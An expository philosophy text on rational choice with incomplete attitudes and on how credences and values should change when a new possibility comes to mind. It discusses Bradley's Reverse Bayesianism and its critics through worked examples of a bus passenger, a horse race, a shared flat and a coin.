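So far we have assumed that the passenger already has a value for a standstill, which her coarse table may or may not agree with. Many people have no such value until they think about the matter. In the chapter *Imprecise Bayesianism*, which opens his book's part on bounded agents, Bradley (2017) drops the assumption that people have a definite attitude to every prospect they consider. He aims to say what full rationality requires of people who lack such attitudes, rather than to lower the standard for them. His article *Revising incomplete attitudes* represents such a person by a set of permissible probability and desirability functions, where the standard theory uses one of each.

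The 2015 draft bases this approach on coherently extendable preferences. A person's attitudes are coherently extendable if she could add the missing ones without contradiction. Seamus Bradley lists the failure to meet this condition as a separate kind of inconsistency, since a person's existing attitudes may be free of contradiction but impossible to complete consistently. Suppose the passenger thinks a standstill more likely than light traffic, and light traffic more likely than heavy traffic, but has never compared a standstill with heavy traffic. To be consistent with these two judgements, she must think a standstill more likely than heavy traffic. But that is impossible, because every standstill is a case of heavy traffic.

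For someone with incomplete attitudes, agreement means that her coarse judgements fit at least one coherent set of finer ones. Checking for this can expose mistakes. For example, if she already values slow traffic below 0 and a standstill even lower, no coherent way of filling in her other attitudes will support a value of 0 for the coarse outcome that combines the two.

But the condition is very easy to meet for someone who has no finer attitudes yet. The value of 0 for heavy traffic extends coherently if slow traffic is worth 1 and a standstill −1.5, or if both are worth 0. When she thinks about losing the appointment, she may find that a standstill is worth −6.5 to her, and then she should walk. Her original table was coherently extendable but still led to a choice she would reject on reflection, because the condition requires only that some way of filling in the detail would support her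 choice, even if she wouldn't fill it in that way.

Sets of permissible functions can show her uncertainty before she chooses. If she can say only that a standstill is worth between −6.5 and −1.5, the coarse cell should contain the range from −2 to 0, and the bus is worth between 0.5 and 1.5. Walking is worth 1, so neither act is clearly better. Seamus Bradley complains that most of the book's discussion of severe uncertainty is still about decision rules that rank all the options. He prefers rules that exclude obviously bad options and may leave the rest unranked. That seems right for the bus, since using a rule to pick one act from those ranges would mean settling a question about her values that she hasn't answered.

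Shafer would question whether the passenger has finer attitudes for the coarse model to match. He thinks people construct their small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. A finer table would then be a second argument, which could be worse than the first if the passenger had to invent most of its numbers. This is a useful warning against splitting states for its own sake, but it doesn't justify ignoring a possible standstill once she has thought of it and knows she cares about it.

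### Why there is no general test

Mongin and Baccelli's complaint about endlessly divisible prospects matters more here than it did for the choice of a table. The prospects in Bolker's theorem must essentially be structured like sets of points on a line from 0 to 1, with sets of zero length ignored. Single points have zero length, so there is no finest description. Savage could judge a small world against a grand one, even if the grand one was imaginary, but in Jeffrey's theory any table the passenger checks against could be refined again. A perfectly coherent agent doesn't need to check, because her values average correctly at every level, but a bounded agent has attitudes at only a few levels. There are versions of the theorem for finite sets of prospects, but they lose the result that limits how far the probabilities and desirabilities can vary.

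Because Bradley allows incomplete preferences, the passenger doesn't need an opinion on every subdivision of the traffic, though there must be a coherent way to extend the opinions she does have. Allowing incompleteness makes the theory less demanding, but it doesn't establish whether her coarse table leads to the choice she would accept after more thought.

Bradley offers no general test of whether a coarse model agrees with a finer one, and the bus example shows why the coarse table alone can't provide such a test. The same table, with 0 for heavy traffic, is compatible with a standstill worth −1.5 and with one worth −6.5, and these values support different acts. The decision maker has to consult her attitudes to outcomes the table leaves out, but she may not need a precise value. If slow traffic is worth 1 and her credences are right, she only has to decide whether a standstill is worth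 more or less than −4.

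## Revising the model when a new possibility comes to mind

The bus passenger must think of a standstill before she can ask whether it is worth more or less than −4. Philosophers call this step, in which she considers a possibility for the first time, awareness growth. It gives a person new possibilities or distinctions, and she may have no idea yet which of them are true, whereas learning a fact rules out possibilities she already had in mind.

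Bayesian theory has a standard rule for learning facts, known as conditionalisation. When an agent learns E, her credence in any prospect B should become her old credence in B given E:

New P(B) = P(B and E) / P(E)

Suppose a bettor thinks that only two horses, Speedy and Steady, can run in a race, and that their chances of winning are 0.6 and 0.4. Whatever she learns about them, conditionalisation only moves credence from one to the other, so their total stays at 1, which leaves none for a third horse. Adding a third horse to the model beforehand with a credence of 0 wouldn't help. If B is that horse winning and E is what she learns, P(B and E) can't be greater than P(B), so conditionalisation would keep the credence at 0.

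In *Changing Your Mind*, a later chapter of his book, Bradley (2017) lists other changes that the classical theory can't fully handle. People form opinions where they had none, suspend opinions when their evidence turns out to be unreliable, and extend their attitudes to prospects they have just become aware of. None of these changes can happen to an agent who has an opinion about everything from the start.

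### Inattention and unawareness

In his 2022 replies, Bradley distinguishes four layers of prospects, according to how available they are to the agent.

| Layer | Bradley's example |
|---|---|
| She is paying attention to the prospect | What rationality requires, while he is writing about it |
| She has an attitude to it but isn't paying attention | Whether there is milk in his fridge |
| She could consider it but has formed no attitude | Whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges |
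| She is strictly unaware of it | For an ancient Egyptian, which smartphone has the longest battery life |

The standstill was probably in one of the two middle layers, since the passenger knows that traffic can stop and would have needed only a reminder to think of it. Bradley allows that "inattention" may be a better word for such cases. He prefers to begin with possibilities about which the agent has no information, because this separates the effect of awareness growth from the effects of new evidence and new inferences.

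In Bradley's horse race example, the bettor hears at the last minute that a third horse is running, about which she knows nothing. Bradley applies three principles to her revision. Her new model must include the possibility that this horse runs and wins (success), her new credences must be consistent (consistency), and she should change only the parts of her credal state that she has been given reason to revise (conservatism). He adds that merely hearing of a new possibility doesn't change the balance of reasons between the old ones, so Speedy should remain as probable relative to Steady as before. If the horses run differently in a larger field, the news also contains evidence, which she has to take into account.

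### Keeping credences and keeping ratios

What Conservatism requires depends on how the model grows. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani (2020) explains Bradley's two rules with an example about tomorrow's weather. At first you consider eight prospects: cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny weather, each either cold or hot. Then you realise that it may also be humid or dry. This refinement splits the eight prospects into sixteen. In the book, Bradley holds that finding one's prospects "too coarse does not give one any reason to change one's attitude" to them. If your credence in cold and cloudy weather was 0.2, it stays at 0.2, divided between the humid and dry versions.

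Now suppose you had instead thought of mist, which is incompatible with the other four kinds of weather. Adding it is an expansion, which takes the model from eight prospects to ten. The old credences have to fall so that mist can have a share of the total, but Bradley wants the agent to "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". If rainy and cold had a credence of 0.4 and snowy and cold had 0.1, the first must stay four times as probable as the second. Giving mist 0.2 would reduce them to 0.32 and 0.08.

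The third horse is also an expansion. If the bettor gives it a 0.25 chance of winning, she has 0.75 left to divide in the old ratio, so Speedy gets 0.45 and Steady 0.30. She has to judge the 0.25 for herself, because the rule doesn't supply it. An even-money bet of £10 on Speedy used to have an expected gain of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = £2. It now has an expected loss of £1, since (0.45 × 10) − (0.55 × 10) = −1. The bet has an expected loss whenever her credence that the third horse will win exceeds one sixth. But a bet on Speedy to beat Steady, with stakes returned if the third horse wins, is still worth taking.

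Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, uses a betting argument to show why the old credences can't stay the same. With credences of 0.6 that Speedy will win and 0.4 that Steady will, the bettor would pay £6 for a ticket worth £10 if Speedy wins and £4 for a ticket worth £10 if Steady wins. She gets her £10 back if either of them wins and loses it all if the third horse wins, so she can lose money but can't gain any.

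### Whether a new feature changes an old value

Bradley's rule for refinement is about attitudes in general, so it seems to cover desirabilities too. If the bus passenger applied it strictly, she would keep the value of 0 for heavy traffic after noticing that traffic may stop. With slow traffic worth 1, as before, a standstill would have to be worth −1.5. She would be basing her judgment of how bad it is to lose the appointment on a number she chose without thinking about losing it.

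Conservatism doesn't require this, because it applies only to attitudes she has no reason to revise. Her judgement that a standstill is much worse than −1.5 gives her a reason to change the 0. Just noticing that heavy traffic comes in two kinds would not, since she might not care which kind she meets.

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend Bradley's refinement from credences to values and reach a similar view. They allow an agent's old credences and values to change in a refinement, and require only that her present value for an act equal the value she expects it to have, on average, after thinking about it in more detail. If the passenger expects that more thought could only lower her value for the bus, she should lower it now.

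They also prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining her values before she acts. In the bus example, suppose the passenger thinks that reflection is equally likely to change the value of heavy traffic from 0 to −2 or to 2. The bus would then be worth 0.5 or 2.5. If she acts at once, she takes the bus, which is worth 1.5 to her. If she thinks first, she walks in the bad case for a value of 1 and takes the bus in the good case for 2.5, which averages 1.75. Thinking is therefore worth 0.25 to her, minus the value of the time it takes. But a person can only make this calculation if she has some idea of how reflection might turn out, and she may have none about a possibility she has never thought of.

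### The other tenant and the other tails

A single condition covers both of Bradley's rules for credences. For any two old possibilities A and B,

New P(A) / New P(B) = Old P(A) / Old P(B)

The refinement rule also satisfies this condition, because credences that stay the same keep their ratios. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the condition in 2013 and named it Reverse Bayesianism. In their model, the states that an expansion adds are always incompatible with the old ones, as Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. Bradley applies the condition to propositions of every kind, and it fails for ones that overlap with the new possibility.

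In Mahtani's first example, you are staying at a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also assign 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

Let x be your new credence that the other tenant is singing. The landlord and Bob were equally probable, so Reverse Bayesianism gives each of them (1 − x)/2. But the landlord and "a tenant" were also equally probable, and they still cover every case, so each must keep 0.5. Your credence in the landlord must therefore equal both (1 − x)/2 and 0.5. This is possible only if x is 0, which means you can't give the other tenant any credence even after thinking of him.

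The second example has the same form. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You have a credence of 0.5 in each of heads, tails and lion. You then become aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. By the same calculation, your credence in Stonehenge must be 0.

Mahtani thinks the two cases call for different responses. In the flat, the landlord and Bob should stay equally probable, and the probability that a tenant is singing should rise. With the coin, heads and tails should stay equally probable, and only your credence in the lion should fall. Your old credences were the same in both cases, so no rule based only on those credences and the logical relations between the possibilities can produce both responses.

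### Choosing an embedding

Bradley calls the objection "completely sound" and adopts a repair from the philosopher Joe Roussos. Before applying Reverse Bayesianism, the agent must choose an embedding, which maps each possibility in the old model to the one that stands for it in the new model. The contradiction arose because the old possibility "tenant" had two counterparts at once, Bob alone and Bob or the other tenant. The rule is consistent once the agent chooses one of them. If she gives the new possibility a probability of 0.2, the results are as follows.

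| Embedding | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Refinement | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The expansion embedding matches the old "tenant" with Bob alone, so he remains as probable as the landlord. The refinement embedding matches the old "tails" with both engravings together, so the lion and Stonehenge share its probability of 0.5. If you wrongly used the expansion embedding for the coin, you would calculate an expected loss of £2 on an even-money bet of £10 on heads. You would then refuse a fair bet on a fair coin because you had heard about the Stonehenge engraving.

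Bradley finds it intuitive that the flat is a case of expansion and the coin a case of refinement, but he grants that Reverse Bayesianism still needs a fuller account of why we should choose one embedding over another. The reasons behind the old credences may help. You gave tails 0.5 because the coin is fair, regardless of the engraving. You gave "tenant" 0.5 because you could think of one tenant and one landlord. If you had known of a rota that reserves the shower for tenants on half of all mornings, thinking of another tenant should lower your credence in Bob and leave the landlord at 0.5, as with the coin.

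Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, develops the repair in this direction. He divides awareness growth into two stages. In the first, the agent revises her stock of propositions and decides which new ones to identify with which old ones. In the second, she extends her credences to the new stock, for which she may use a reformulated Reverse Bayesianism. He proposes that she make the identifications conservatively, keeping her earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities wherever the discovery doesn't affect it. For example, hearing about Stonehenge doesn't affect her reasoning that a coin has two sides. He spells out the proposal only for a special case and calls it partial, so it solves only part of the problem that Bradley left open.

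### Attitudes the agent may already have had

Mahtani draws the more radical conclusion that people often have attitudes to possibilities they aren't conscious of, in the form of dispositions to bet, agree or be surprised. Suppose you are running the kitchen tap when the singer shouts to the landlord that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly interested, but a close friend who had often stayed in the flat and never heard of a third resident would be astonished. Neither had consciously considered another tenant, so Mahtani attributes the difference to their earlier, unconscious attitudes.

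If those attitudes include credences, ordinary conditionalisation may be enough. Something in the singer's voice might make you think of another tenant and also be evidence that a tenant is singing. Seeing a Stonehenge coin would make you think of Stonehenge without being evidence for tails. Mahtani admits that possibilities also come to mind without new evidence, and that changes of credence in such cases are a general problem for Bayesians. She doesn't try to explain cases that involve radically new concepts.

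Bradley replies with an example in which he has never heard of a bird called the quetzal, but is disposed to accept even-money bets on any claim about unfamiliar things whose names begin with "q". He would then bet at even odds that quetzals can fly, but this doesn't show that he has a matching credence or ought to adopt one. A disposition to bet is a sign of credence only if the person can rationally assess the bet's expected value.

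The reply works against arbitrary betting habits, but the difference between Mahtani's two visitors isn't arbitrary, because they know different things about the flat. That knowledge can also explain their surprise without any earlier credence in another tenant, since each of them can draw on it when the possibility comes up. On this reading Mahtani is right, as Bradley accepts, that the agent needs more information than Reverse Bayesianism uses, but that information needn't be a hidden credence.

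De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement. Someone who has received a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems must also have a credence in "other". When she first hears of short stories, she splits "other" into short stories and whatever still remains. On this view, the bettor should also have kept some credence for "another horse". If she had given it 0.25 from the start, hearing of the third horse would have changed nothing, and she would never have liked the even-money bet on Speedy.

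In his book, Bradley rejected such a catch-all prospect because he saw no basis for assigning a probability to something the agent knows nothing about. De Canson answers that people can know a lot about it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, "other" may be easier to judge than "novel". Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may use a catch-all but doubt that rationality requires it. Including one seems good advice for anyone who suspects that her list is incomplete, but it doesn't help the bettor who was sure there were only two horses, since she has no credence in "other" to divide.

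### When noticing changes the balance of reasons

Steele and Stefánsson argue against the assumption that a new possibility doesn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In their example, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to their being just warm friends, although you had already considered both possibilities.

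Refinement can have the same effect. In another of their examples, you are wondering whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. Then it occurs to you that the language may be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more probable.

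Bradley would separate two steps here, first the growth in awareness, which keeps the ratios, and then an inference that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps to justify the second. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) also uses two steps, treating learning an unfamiliar fact as becoming aware of it and then conditioning on it. But in the party example there is no such fact to condition on, because nobody has told you that there will be a party. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows for both views. A person may have taken in further information by the time anyone can elicit her beliefs, and sometimes becoming aware is itself informative. For someone deciding whether to confront her partner, the number of steps matters little, as long as she doesn't stop after the first.

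Steele and Stefánsson conclude that Reverse Bayesianism holds only for pairs of old possibilities to which the discovery is evidentially irrelevant. In the formal version that Mahtani examines, this means that both are incompatible with the new possibility, or that supposing it true would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The restriction gives the right answer for the flat but not for the coin. Heads and "lion" are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so they must stay equally probable, and giving Stonehenge a probability of 0.2 reduces that of heads to 0.4.

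Other people often raise the new possibility, and they may have motives for doing so. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies someone who offers contracts to a better-informed party and may learn of new possibilities from that party's disclosures. It notes that simply spreading credence over whatever the party reveals could conflict with the party's incentives, so it applies Reverse Bayesianism only to the kinds of party that the person offering the contracts can't rule out after the disclosure. The bettor should be similarly careful if she hears of the third horse from a bookmaker who wants her to bet on it.

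Pettigrew doubts that there is any strict rule. He applies six arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth. Some yield no constraint. Others require only that a person's present credence be a weighted average of the credences she might later adopt. This permits strange plans. For example, someone with a credence of 1/2 that her friend Jan is on the left could plan to drop to 5/12 if she learns to distinguish socialists from communists, provided she would rise to 7/12 on learning an equally irrelevant distinction on the right. The remaining arguments support keeping old credences through a refinement, but only while the person still regards them as authoritative. She may stop doing so when she realises that she would have started from different credences had she known of the new possibility.

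Pettigrew's example is someone who gives 1/3 each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then discovers that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. He thinks she may reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four, which raises her credence in "liberal" to 1/2 and breaks Bradley's refinement rule. The same reasoning would be absurd for the coin, where it would raise the credence in tails to 2/3 because there are two engravings. The coin's fairness supports the old credence in tails, while the credences about Jan came only from dividing evenly over a list. Similarly, the bus passenger should keep her 0.5 for heavy traffic when she splits it into slow traffic and a standstill if that number came from traffic reports, but she has reason to reconsider it if she chose it only because her table had two columns.
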